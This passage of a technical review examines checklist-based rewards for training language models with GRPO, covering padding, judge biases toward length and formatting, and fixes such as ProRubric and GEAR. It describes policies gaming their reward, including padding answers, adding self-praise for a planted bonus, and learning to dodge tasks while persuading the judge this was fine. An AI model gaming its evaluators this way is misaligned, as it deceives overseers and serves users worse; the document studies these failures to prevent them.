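In the same study's edit test, on a checklist of 27 equal criteria, naming an item without discussing it raised the score by about two criteria on average, and adding correct but unrequested material raised it by about six. For an overall-quality item of weight 9 to cancel these gains on average, d would have to be at least 0.22 for the empty mention and 0.68 for the unrequested material. A judge would therefore have to fail answers with unrequested material far more often than the original answers, even though everything added is true and relevant.

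A lighter item might not deter such padding. Suppose the item's weight is the checklist's total weight divided by k, padding raises the original reward by a fraction g, and d is the drop in the item's pass rate from focused to padded answers. Padding then increases the combined reward whenever g is greater than d/k. The study's k ranges from two to five. At k = 2, the item offsets the 22.7-point gain from unrequested material if d is at least 0.45. At k = 5, it can offset at most 20 points, so padding would still increase the combined reward even if the judge passed every focused answer and failed every padded one.

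These are averages from edits to an untrained model's answers, and a policy might find padding that raises the score by more or less. Still, they show that a developer who adds an overall-quality item must also choose a weight for it that matches how much padding can raise the score and how reliably the judge penalizes it.

When its weight is high enough, the overall-quality item favors useful additions over padding, rather than simply discouraging long answers. Telling the user with the cut hand when to seek urgent care might satisfy a criterion without making the judge less likely to pass the response, so it would still increase the reward. A paragraph on nutrition might also satisfy a criterion but make the judge less likely to pass the response, so it might not increase the reward. Supporters want the policy to learn this distinction.

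Under an all-or-nothing reward like that of He and colleagues, a response that fails the overall-quality item gets no reward, but this deters padding only if the judge reliably fails padded responses. Let q be the probability that a response meets all the other criteria and p the probability that it passes the added item. If the judge's verdict on the added item is independent of the rest, the expected reward is q·p, so padding increases the expected reward if it raises q by a larger factor than it lowers p. For example, if padding raises q from 0.2 to 0.5 and lowers p from 0.9 to 0.5, the expected reward rises from 0.18 to 0.25.

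### What a yes/no item cannot penalise

A yes/no item charges for padding only once. After a response has failed, making it worse costs nothing more, while every further criterion it meets still earns a point. With 27 criteria and an item of weight 9, three responses to the same prompt might score as follows:

| Response | Criteria met | Overall-quality item | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused | 12 | pass | 21/36 = 0.58 |
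| Padded | 18 | fail | 18/36 = 0.50 |
| Exhaustive | 25 | fail | 25/36 = 0.69 |

With the item, moderately padded answers score lower than focused ones, but extremely padded answers still score highest. Any response that fails the item but meets at least 22 criteria scores higher than the focused one. A policy that writes only focused and moderately padded answers will therefore learn to prefer the focused ones. But a policy that already writes exhaustive answers will lose points by trimming a few paragraphs, unless it cuts enough to pass the item.

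The other limit is that, under GRPO, the item has no effect when every response in a group gets the same verdict on it. This need not be rare. If each of eight responses passes independently with probability p, the chance that all eight verdicts match is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸

At a pass rate of 50%, this happens in fewer than 1% of groups. It happens in 43% of groups when the pass rate is 90% or 10%, and in 66% when it is 95% or 5%. Responses to the same prompt tend to share strengths and faults, so real verdicts probably match more often than in this calculation.

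*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports an extreme variant in which the researchers rewrote the whole checklist as a single description of a good response, and the judge gave each response one pass or fail. About two thirds of the groups of eight responses then had identical rewards, so the policy learned nothing from them. If an overall-quality item is instead added to an ordinary checklist and every response in a group gets the same verdict on it, the other criteria still separate the responses. The policy then learns from those criteria alone, which still give it an incentive to pad.

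The item is therefore most useful when some responses in a group pass and others fail. Early in training, nearly all responses may be focused enough to pass, so the checklist can reward small amounts of padding without the item offsetting it. If the policy later pads everything, all its responses may fail, and the checklist again rewards whichever one covers the most. Between these stages, the item can favour the focused responses, but that period may be short, since most of the loss of appropriateness in the plain checklist runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* came early.

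A graded item would ease both problems. Viswanathan and colleagues had their judge score each criterion from 0 to 100 and averaged 25 such scores. With grades like these, an answer can lose a little credit for one needless paragraph and more for ten, and two padded answers can get different scores. In the break-even condition, d becomes the fall in the average grade as a fraction of the full scale. Grades help only if the judge gives different grades to answers of different quality, and without a checklist this same judge gave 100 to both the correct translation and the garbled one.

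Another option is to compare responses directly. When the total rewards in a group tie exactly, *ConRub-Med* derives the advantages from pairwise comparisons, and in its ablations this step improved generalization more than its changes to scoring did. But requiring tied totals would make this method unreliable for an overall-quality item. Eight padded responses can all fail the item and still have different totals because they meet different numbers of criteria. To restore the item's influence, the judge would have to compare the responses on overall quality whenever they all receive the same verdict on that item.

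## The case that an overall-quality item adds a second target to exploit

Sceptics point out that an overall-quality item adds one more score from a fallible judge. The judge has to infer from the text whether an answer helped the person who asked, and its biases towards length, formatting or a confident tone can affect the result. Training on a checklist already gives a policy an incentive to write long answers. If the judge treats length and polish as signs of quality, a long, polished answer scores higher on both the checklist and the overall item, which reinforces the padding the item was meant to prevent.

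The item can also create incentives that the checklist lacks. No criterion in the tetanus example concerns headings or bullet points, but once the judge's overall impression counts, a policy can earn reward by adding them if the judge tends to score responses with them higher.

Under GRPO, even a slight preference in the judge can matter. Suppose four responses are equally good, but two have headings and the judge grades those a little higher, so the rewards are 0.60, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.62. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the responses with headings get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. The advantages were the same in the tetanus example, where the gap in reward was ten times larger.

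### When a second score helps

Whether a second score helps depends on how its errors relate to the checklist's. In the invented example below, a policy can write three answers to the same prompt. Each step of padding lowers true quality by 10 points and raises the checklist score by 15. Three judges each give every answer an overall grade, and the reward is the average of that grade and the checklist score.

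| | Focused | Padded | Heavily padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Checklist score | 50 | 65 | 80 |
| Grade from a judge that dislikes excess | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Reward with that judge | 60 | 57.5 | 55 |
| Grade from an accurate judge | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Reward with that judge | 60 | 62.5 | 65 |
| Grade from a judge that likes length | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| Reward with that judge | 60 | 70 | 80 |

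The judge biased against excess overstates the harm of padding, while the checklist score doesn't reflect it. These errors are opposite, so the average of the two scores ranks the three answers correctly even though neither score is accurate. With the accurate judge, the heavily padded answer still wins because the true loss of quality is too small to offset the checklist's error.

More weight on the grade can fix the second case but not the third. If each step of padding changes the grade by g points, and the grade counts α times as much as the checklist, each step changes the reward by

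(15 + α·g) / (1 + α)

For the judge biased against excess, g is −20, so padding lowers the reward once α exceeds 0.75. For the accurate judge, g is −10 and the threshold is 1.5. For the judge biased toward length, g is +5, so padding raises the reward at every weight. Averaging in that judge's grade shrinks the gain per step from 15 points to 10, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes this difference when the responses differ only in padding.

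A yes/no item works the same way. Padding raises the total reward if it satisfies more than v·d additional criteria, where v is the item's weight and d is how much padding lowers the item's pass rate. If the judge passes padded answers more often than focused ones, d is negative and no weight deters padding.

The checklist's error in this example is realistic, because Mahmoud and colleagues found a link between criteria that require something to be present and longer answers. They found no such link for criteria that require something to be absent. It is still unclear which of the three judges a real judge resembles.

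### What judges prefer

The worry about length is older than checklist training. In earlier reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learned from people's choices between answers and gave each new answer a single score. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter policies this way on three datasets. On WebGPT, a set of open-ended questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained, compared with 27% for a dialogue dataset and 53% for technical questions.

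They then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the policy trained with the reward model. In dialogue, the figures were 64% and 63%. Any preference for length among the AI evaluators can't fully explain these results. The length-trained WebGPT policy averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time.

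*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily a developer could exploit a judge's preference for longer answers. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with those of a baseline. One model's win rate was 22.9% when the researchers asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked for as much detail as possible. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to 41.9%–51.6%. It also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of models closer to one based on people's votes.

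A later paper, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), examines biases besides length in models that predict human preferences, including biases toward lists, jargon and vagueness. It uses "vagueness" to mean broad statements that touch on many aspects superficially. These resemble what a policy writes when it names checklist items without discussing them.

Soumik (2026), in a different paper also called *Judging the Judges*, tested separately how formatting and length affected the choices of five judges from 2024 and 2025. One set of pairs presented the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings and bullet points. Another paired an answer with an expanded version about 2.8 times as long. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the formatted or longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the plain or shorter one.

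| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Formatting was the more common weakness. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time on the same pairs. Easier reading may not fully explain the judges' preference.

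Newer judges respond to length in a way that weakens the sceptics' case. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, gave pairs of answers to five models released in 2026 and to older ones. They padded one answer in each pair with redundant sentences and counted how many verdicts changed, beyond those that would change if the judge saw the same pair twice. Padding the worse answer changed 16 in 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo but at most 3 for the 2026 judges. Padding the better answer changed 10 to 19 in 100 for the 2026 judges, which penalised padding even though they were instructed to ignore length. Current judges therefore resemble the first judge in the invented example when the padding is plain repetition.

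Trained policies also pad with true and relevant material, which this test left out. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) suggests that judges may be more vulnerable to this kind of padding. It examines judges that favour the more informative-looking answer to a question about an image, even when that answer is wrong. The judges were right more than 65% of the time when informativeness was misleading in 32% of pairs, but barely beat chance when it was misleading in half. The paper measures this preference for apparent completeness separately from length. Judges of text alone may behave differently.

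The 2026 judges were no less sensitive to tone than older ones. When Lukassen and colleagues used an answer rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, 29 to 38% of verdicts changed beyond chance, compared with 30% for GPT-4o. The rewriting may also have made some answers less clear, and none of the four tones was confident. The test therefore shows that tone can sway a judge, but not that a confident tone would earn more reward.

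In all these tests, judges compared two answers side by side, but for an overall-quality item a judge usually marks one answer alone. A graded score can also reveal biases that a comparison hides. Lukassen and colleagues tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. In their tests of tone, fake citations, answer order and claimed majorities, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on about a fifth of prompts without changing its verdict. If a developer used such a probability as the reward, these shifts would affect the policy's training.

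### Policies trained on one overall score

Training on an overall score alone shows how a policy exploits that score. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train small policies on a single grade from 0 to 9. The grades came from small judges trained to imitate how a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, graded example answers. The larger model also scored the finished policies, so the training grades and the final test were both based on its grading.

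With judges that graded immediately, the training reward kept rising while the larger model's scores eventually fell. With judges that reasoned before grading, both rose. But the researchers read the answers and found that the policies had learned a formula for avoiding the task and persuading the judge that this was appropriate. One of these policies, trained from the small Llama-3.1-8B, also misled GPT-4.1, winning about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

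The two kinds of judge had looked much more alike before this training began, when their agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers differed only modestly. A judge can therefore do well on fixed answers and still fail once a policy learns to exploit its mistakes.

A checklist would limit this trick, because an answer that avoids the task meets few criteria, but it would not protect against a complete answer that is padded. Using both scores discourages an exploit only when raising one score that way lowers the other, and padding may lower neither.

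The evidence on how overall scores affect length is mixed. In *RLAR* (2026), a study of reward design across several kinds of task, policies trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote answers 30% longer than policies whose rewards came partly from fixed rules. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a medical policy trained on a single 1-to-10 score for the whole checklist wrote about 10,700 characters per answer. That was more than three times as many as the untrained model wrote and only slightly fewer than the policy trained on the weighted sum. The judge read the checklist before grading, so the length may reflect the criteria as much as the judge's own preferences.

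Criteria-based rewards don't always make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), one such reward for health questions cut the average answer from 683 tokens to 364. Shorter answers can still contain other kinds of shortcut, according to the paper.

### Planting a bias and watching a policy find it

Natural biases are hard to study because nobody can observe true quality, and a judge may have several biases at once. Wang and colleagues therefore ran their self-praise experiment in CHERRL, an environment they built to plant one bias at a time in the reward. One judge scores the response on its criteria, and a second checks for an irrelevant feature:

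reward = criteria score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. This has the same structure as a checklist with a separate overall score, in the extreme case where the second score contains no information about quality.

They planted four preferences, for specific words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular output format. Each was tested separately on health questions and on VerInstruct, a dataset of detailed instructions. The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings, though the time it took varied widely:

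| Planted preference | Training data | Step when exploitation began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 478 | 0.53 |
| Output format | VerInstruct | 301 | 0.86 |
| Specific words | VerInstruct | 116 | 1.09 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 0.57 |
| Specific words | Health | 91 | 0.91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Health | 68 | 1.02 |

The odds ratio measures whether answers with the feature tended to get higher criteria scores (above 1) or lower ones (below 1) during the first 60 steps, before exploitation began. Within each dataset, the policy exploited the bias sooner when the odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the real criteria makes features with a high odds ratio more common, which gives the policy more chances to discover the bonus. Six runs are too few to establish this explanation, but the pattern also held when the researchers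 changed the size of the bonus.

The policy never exploited the bonus for blessings on VerInstruct or the one for format on health questions. The researchers think these features were too rare there for the policy to find the bonus in time. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) states more generally that training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy sometimes produces it and the judge rewards it. A list of a judge's biases is therefore not enough to predict what a policy will learn.

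CHERRL did not include a preference for length, but its results suggest that a policy would find one quickly. A policy's answers already vary in length, and longer ones tend to meet more criteria. Longer answers are also easy to produce. The preferred format spread more slowly after the policy found it, and Qwen3-4B could produce it only 66% of the time when asked, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

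However, the planted bonus was large. It was 0.5, and CHERRL counted any criteria score above 0.5 as success on the task. Real biases may be weaker and less consistent. CHERRL shows that a policy can find a bias in a second score, but not that an ordinary overall-quality item contains one worth exploiting.

### Opposite verdicts on the same science answers

The clearest sign of such a bias is that the two rubric-free judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disagreed about the science policy. They compared its answers with the untrained model's on 100 research questions for each of three training runs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times.

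| Judge | Preferred the untrained model | No stable preference | Preferred the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3 | 35 | 262 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 151 | 134 | 15 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro also checked each answer for redundancy as part of its appropriateness score. In pairs where it preferred the trained policy, that policy's answers passed this check 0% to 1% of the time, depending on the run, compared with 35% to 42% for the untrained model's answers.

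DeepSeek-V4-Pro therefore preferred the padded answers even though it had detected the padding. Its other marks do little to explain this preference. Across all the questions, the trained policy's pass rate for suiting the user's context fell by 14 to 18 points, and its pass rate for dealing with the main request first rose by only 1 point. Coverage on ResearchQA, the benchmark that supplied the questions, did improve, from 51.8 to 62.9.

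If developers had used DeepSeek-V4-Pro's preference as the overall score in science, they would have rewarded the padding they wanted to discourage, whereas GPT-5.6-luna's preference would have penalised it. They could not have predicted DeepSeek-V4-Pro's preference in science from its results in medicine, where it tended to prefer the untrained model, because whether it favours long answers depends on the subject.

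Calling this preference a bias assumes that the padded science answers are worse. Someone surveying a research topic may want a broad answer and tolerate some repetition, and no researchers judged these pairs, so the assumption is untested. But the disagreement is a problem for the item either way, because "overall quality" doesn't specify how much completeness should count, and two capable judges weighted it differently.

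### Wording the item to penalise excess

Supporters can reply that these results concern judges applying their own preferences. An overall-quality item can instead tell the judge to fail answers with unnecessary material, as the universal requirement of Viswanathan and colleagues does. Instructions do affect judges. In Soumik's tests, asking Claude Sonnet 4 to reason step by step raised its agreement with people by 7.3 percentage points, though no combination of judge and method exceeded 71%. In the work of Sun and colleagues, self-praise helped answers win until an instruction against it made it a losing tactic.

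However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's instructions in the science comparisons already covered excess. It had to consider, in order, whether an answer dealt with the question, suited the user, was accurate and avoided unnecessary length. Completeness could outweigh the last of these. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged redundancy separately, nothing could outweigh the padding, and almost every padded answer failed. This favours a narrow item about excess over a broad one that also covers usefulness and fit, but a narrow item loses much of what supporters hoped to gain from judging the whole response.

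A warning against manipulation is not enough either. Liu, Yu and colleagues added a rule and other safeguards to the grading prompt after policies gamed their judges in early experiments, but the policies described above still learned their formula. A rule helps most when it describes a fault precisely, which is hard to do before the fault appears.

The edit test in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers more encouragement for a worded item. The researchers repeated it with the same medical answers after adding their overall-quality item to the checklist:

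| Edit | Change in reward, checklist alone | Change in reward, with the item |
|---|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without discussing it | +7.3 | +3.0 |
| Recommend a risky test the patient does not need | +0.3 | −4.6 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Reword the answer, keeping its meaning | +1.1 | +1.7 |

The overall-quality item cut the reward for an empty mention by more than half, to not much more than the score change from harmless rewording. It also made the needless test lower the score. At least here, the judge's verdicts offset the checklist's errors instead of compounding them. But deleting the most important advice still barely lowered the score.

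This comparison did not test adding correct, relevant material that nobody had requested, the edit that had raised scores the most under the checklist alone. A judge's bias toward completeness is also most likely to override an instruction about scope on this kind of edit. The wording of an overall-quality item can discourage empty mentions without stopping a policy from padding with substantive material.

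## The case that the weighted sum is at fault

Supporters and sceptics of the overall-quality item disagree about what belongs in the weighted sum. A third group objects to the sum itself, because it lets points from easy criteria make up for a missed decision. Those points can also make up for failing an overall-quality item.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes this case by comparing checklists with clinical protocols, in which every requirement of a stage must be met. On this view, developers can keep their criteria and change only how the reward combines them.

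### Crediting criteria in groups

The paper's method, ProRubric, rewrites each checklist once, before training. A language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups, called dimensions, that follow the stages of handling the case. In an urgent medical case, the stages are ruling out danger, choosing tests and deciding where the patient should go. The model then rewrites each group as a short paragraph on what a good answer achieves. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which names something that makes the answer fail the whole dimension. Each dimension has the combined weight of its criteria. During training, the judge returns one true or false verdict per dimension.

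One training prompt comes from a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its 32 criteria become four dimensions:

| Dimension | Weight | Examples of what voids it |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the emergency | 59 | Presenting the situation as non-urgent; not telling the user to avoid food and drink |
| Possible causes | 118 | Giving only harmless explanations; stating a definite diagnosis |
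| Expected tests | 36 | Leaving out CT scans of both regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | Using unexplained jargon; ending without a summary |

An answer that tells the user to go to hospital but doesn't mention food and drink loses all 59 points, a quarter of the total. Most of these clauses also penalise omissions, so a policy can often satisfy them by writing more.

In the idealised formula, the reward for K dimensions is

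R = (W₁S₁ + W₂S₂ + … + W_K·S_K) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K)

where W is a dimension's weight and S is the product of the marks for its criteria:

S = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Each q is 1 if the response meets the criterion (or avoids the fault, for a criterion that describes bad behaviour) and 0 if not. A single 0 makes the whole product 0.

Suppose the tetanus checklist has two dimensions, each with a weight of 5, for treatment (get a booster, wash the cut) and background (signs of infection, symptoms of tetanus, its cause). The short response completes the first and the long response completes the second, so they tie at 0.5, whereas the weighted sum gave the short response 0.5 and the long one 0.7. If the long response mentioned the booster in its last sentence, it would score 1.0, unless a failure clause denied it credit for treatment because it buried the advice.

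### What a single criterion is then worth

Under the weighted sum, making a criterion more likely to be met always pays at the same rate, its share of the total weight. Under grouping, if the policy meets each criterion independently of the others, the rate for criterion i is

(weight of its dimension / total weight) × (probability that all the other criteria in the dimension hold)

Take 20 equal criteria in four dimensions of five. One dimension contains a difficult triage decision, which the policy gets right 10% of the time, and four easy reminders, which it includes 90% of the time. The table shows how much reward, on a scale of 0 to 100, the policy gains by raising one of these probabilities by ten percentage points:

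| Improvement | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| One easy reminder | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| The triage decision | 0.50 | 1.64 |

Grouping makes the triage decision worth nine times as much as a reminder, but this rate depends on how close the dimension is to completion, not on how important the criterion is. If the policy got the triage decision right 90% of the time and one of the reminders right only 10% of the time, the reminder would be worth 1.64.

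The formula suggests that a policy trained on groups should first complete the dimensions that are nearly finished. It did, but so did the policy trained on the weighted sum, in every run. The pattern therefore can't show that the new incentive had an effect.

The edit test gives more direct evidence. The researchers scored the same edited medical answers under each reward, including one that groups the original criteria without rewriting them and one that uses a whole-checklist score:

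| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped, original wording | ProRubric | Whole-checklist score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 | +1.4 |
| Recommend a risky test the patient does not need | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| Reword the answer, keeping its meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

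Grouping alone removes the reward for an empty mention. ProRubric and the whole-checklist score also penalise the needless test. But none of them lowers the score much when the key recommendation is deleted, even though the argument against the sum is mainly about this fault. With grouping, this may be because many of the untrained model's answers already failed the dimension that contained the recommendation, so deleting it could not lower their scores further.

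### Keeping the criteria and changing how they combine

To test whether the weighted sum causes the damage in training, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B three times with each reward, using the same medical prompts. The grouped and whole-checklist versions kept every criterion word for word.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
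| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Grouped, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Whole-checklist score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Appropriateness fell 28.1 points under the weighted sum. Grouping the same criteria recovered 8.9 of those points and the whole-checklist score recovered 10.7, and coverage rose slightly in both cases. The effect was larger in Qwen3-8B, where appropriateness was 62.5 for the untrained model, 29.5 under the weighted sum, about 41 with grouping, 45.8 with ProRubric and 47.6 with the whole-checklist score.

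DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's dimensions and scored the results, which could favour ProRubric. However, appropriateness fell by less than two points when Doubao-lite wrote the dimensions. GPT-5.6-luna also scored all three alternatives above the weighted sum (14.4), though it put ProRubric (20.3) below the whole-checklist score (21.6) and grouping (22.4).

Better weights did not have the same effect. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, and gave a negative weight to criteria that required needless tests. Appropriateness was 25.3, no better than before. Equal weights may not give criteria equal influence either. As *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out, the gap between a judge's scores for met and unmet can be wider on one criterion than on another, so the criterion with the wider gap counts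 for more in the sum. Reducing every score to a yes or no removes this difference but produces many ties.

The training data doesn't seem to be the cause either. When the researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate the responses released with RubricHub, each chosen as the best of six by its checklist score, appropriateness rose to 66.3. Choosing answers with a checklist was therefore harmless here, and the damage came when a policy could keep searching for answers that scored higher.

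*From Structure to Validity* (2026) is compatible with these results, although it found no consistent gain in accuracy from changing how a judge's verdicts are combined. It held the criteria and verdicts fixed and varied only the method of combining them. The best improvement for one judge was 0.27 percentage points. But the experiment tested how well checklists evaluate existing answers, and a formula that ranks ordinary answers well can still reward padding that a policy finds only through training.

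### A partial vindication of holistic judgment

The whole-checklist score, which is a holistic judgment, did about as well as ProRubric in medicine. This partly supports the case for an overall-quality item, because training with a judge that weighed everything together produced a better policy than training with a sum of separate verdicts. However, that judge still had the checklist, whereas an overall-quality item gives the judge only a general description of a good answer.

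ProRubric relies on holistic judgment too. Its instructions for writing dimensions require each to be "judgeable only by reading and understanding the whole answer holistically". The judge reads a dimension's description and decides whether the response satisfies it, rather than multiplying separate marks together, even when the criteria keep their original wording. The experiments therefore changed both the rule for combining criteria and how much the judge considered before each verdict.

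Other variants suggest that the strict all-or-nothing rule isn't essential. Appropriateness was 36.3 when the judge could give partial credit on ProRubric's dimensions, and 36.9 when the researchers merged all the dimensions into one. Removing most of the failure clauses lowered it by only 2.3 points, about as much as it varied between runs. The researchers acknowledge that none of the successful rewards scores each criterion separately and adds up the results.

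### The loss that remains

All of these policies remained far below the untrained model. In a repeat of the experiment, ProRubric slowed the decline in appropriateness but didn't stop it. After 50 steps, appropriateness was 50.3 with ProRubric and 35.9 with the weighted sum, but by step 300 ProRubric's had fallen to 35.3.

The ProRubric policy's answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's. Its answer to "My baby has a fever" met both of the physicians' criteria in 5,277 characters, about half the length of the weighted-sum policy's answer but still a lot for a worried parent to read. In rubric-free comparisons with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the ProRubric policy better than the untrained model 67% of the time, while GPT-5.6-luna rated the untrained model better 80% of the time.

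*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the remaining loss to the sum that ProRubric keeps. Because the reward still adds up the dimensions, a policy can make up for failing one by completing another. Two of the paper's controls count against this explanation. Neither the single-dimension version nor the formula for the whole-checklist score adds anything up, yet both policies ended near 37 and wrote around 10,000 characters. Something other than the formula must cause much of the loss, possibly the checklist itself, which requires a lot of content however a judge combines its items.

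The results also vary by field. In science, the policy trained with the weighted sum lost 11.2 points of appropriateness. Scoring the checklist as a whole recovered 3.2, 1.8 and 0.5 of those points in three runs, and grouping the original criteria recovered 2.6 in the only reported run. Rewriting the criteria one by one, while still summing them, recovered about 2. Only ProRubric, which both groups and rewrites the criteria, recovered more than half of the loss, averaging 7.5 points.

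The researchers suggest that a judge struggles to assess several demanding science criteria joined together. They may be right, but science checklists average only 7.5 criteria, and the same approach worked in medicine, where they average roughly 30. The result is easier to explain if the wording of the criteria matters more in science than the rule for combining them. In dialogue, by contrast, grouping and the whole-checklist score each recovered most of a 7-point loss with the wording unchanged.

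ProRubric also loses some breadth. On ResearchQA, which rewards thorough surveys of a topic, it scored 61.1 against the weighted sum's 62.9, because it sometimes left out niche cases that the weighted-sum policy listed. Its average score across seven benchmarks was 1.3 points higher.

### Other comparisons of the sum and the whole-checklist score

Gunjal and colleagues had already compared the two rewards in the first version of their paper, using checklists written by either GPT-4o or o3-mini. They tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The scores below are on a scale of 0 to 1:

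| Test | Checklist writer | Weighted sum | Whole-checklist score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-4o | 0.298 | 0.319 |
| HealthBench | o3-mini | 0.256 | 0.311 |
| GPQA-Diamond | GPT-4o | 0.303 | 0.366 |
| GPQA-Diamond | o3-mini | 0.333 | 0.386 |

The whole-checklist score did better in every comparison. Gunjal and colleagues concluded that a judge balances criteria better for each prompt than fixed weights can. A policy trained on an overall grade with no checklist scored only 0.249 on HealthBench, so the checklist added something that a general impression did not. The science results are less certain, since accuracy varied by 0.02 to 0.05 across repeated tests. HealthBench's overall score mostly measures whether answers contain what the physicians listed, so higher scores on it don't show that the whole-checklist policy padded less.

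A newer and larger comparison takes length into account. NAVER, a South Korean technology company, built a 31-billion-parameter medical model and tried both rewards while training it. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the results after 200 steps on two versions of HealthBench, one with its hardest conversations and one with conversations from clinicians:

| Test | Weighted sum | Whole-checklist score |
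|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| HealthBench Hard, adjusted for length | 3.8 | 31.9 |
| HealthBench Professional | 68.3 | 64.1 |
| HealthBench Professional, adjusted for length | 44.6 | 53.5 |

The policy trained on the weighted sum met 89.6% of the criteria, compared with 72.9% for the policy trained on the whole-checklist score. But its answers grew to about twice the length, and the whole-checklist policy scored higher once the benchmark penalised length. NAVER chose the whole-checklist score. The adjusted scores depend on how heavily the benchmark penalises length, so they don't establish which answers suited users better. Still, the weighted sum's extra criteria came with much longer answers, even in a far larger model than those in the other experiments.

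### Making one criterion depend on another

Grouping treats all the criteria in a dimension as equally necessary. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead specify which criteria depend on which. For example, credit for using evidence well should count for little if the facts are wrong. In a weighted sum, a criterion can earn points even when the condition that would make it valuable is missing, a fault they call false credit propagation.

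Before training, a language model draws links between the criteria for each prompt. When a criterion has one prerequisite, the method (GEAR) replaces the judge's score p with

p × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

where q is the probability that the response meets the prerequisite, and λ is the share of credit that survives if it doesn't. They set λ at 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the prerequisite decides whether the criterion applies at all.

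Suppose the tetanus checklist's criterion for describing early symptoms depended strongly on its criterion for recommending a booster. The judge assigns a probability of 1 that the long response describes the symptoms, but only 0.1 that it recommends a booster. The adjusted score is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, so the symptom criterion earns 0.56 of its 2 points. The rest of the reward is still a weighted sum.

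Lv and colleagues trained two small models three times each and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| No credit if a prerequisite fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The specific links matter, because rewiring them at random gave a slightly lower HealthBench score than the plain sum. The wording of the criteria also matters, since the average across both models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half of GEAR's gain, when the researchers wrote the same conditions into the criteria and kept the weighted sum.

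The strict version did worse than the weighted sum, which seems at odds with the success of grouping in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. But the two experiments applied strictness at different points. Lv and colleagues used a small judge to mark each criterion separately and then cancelled credit by formula, so one wrong mark could remove points that a response deserved. With ProRubric, the judge reads the related criteria together and can consider the whole before deciding. This suggests that ProRubric's benefit comes more from the broader judgment than from the multiplication in its formula, although the two papers also measured different things.

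Lv and colleagues trained and tested on checklists from the same benchmarks, so they measured something closer to coverage than to appropriateness. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's in 73% of the pairs with a winner, but they were judging how well the answers fitted the checklist. GEAR also can't supply a missing criterion, such as one about focus.

### Hiding criteria at random

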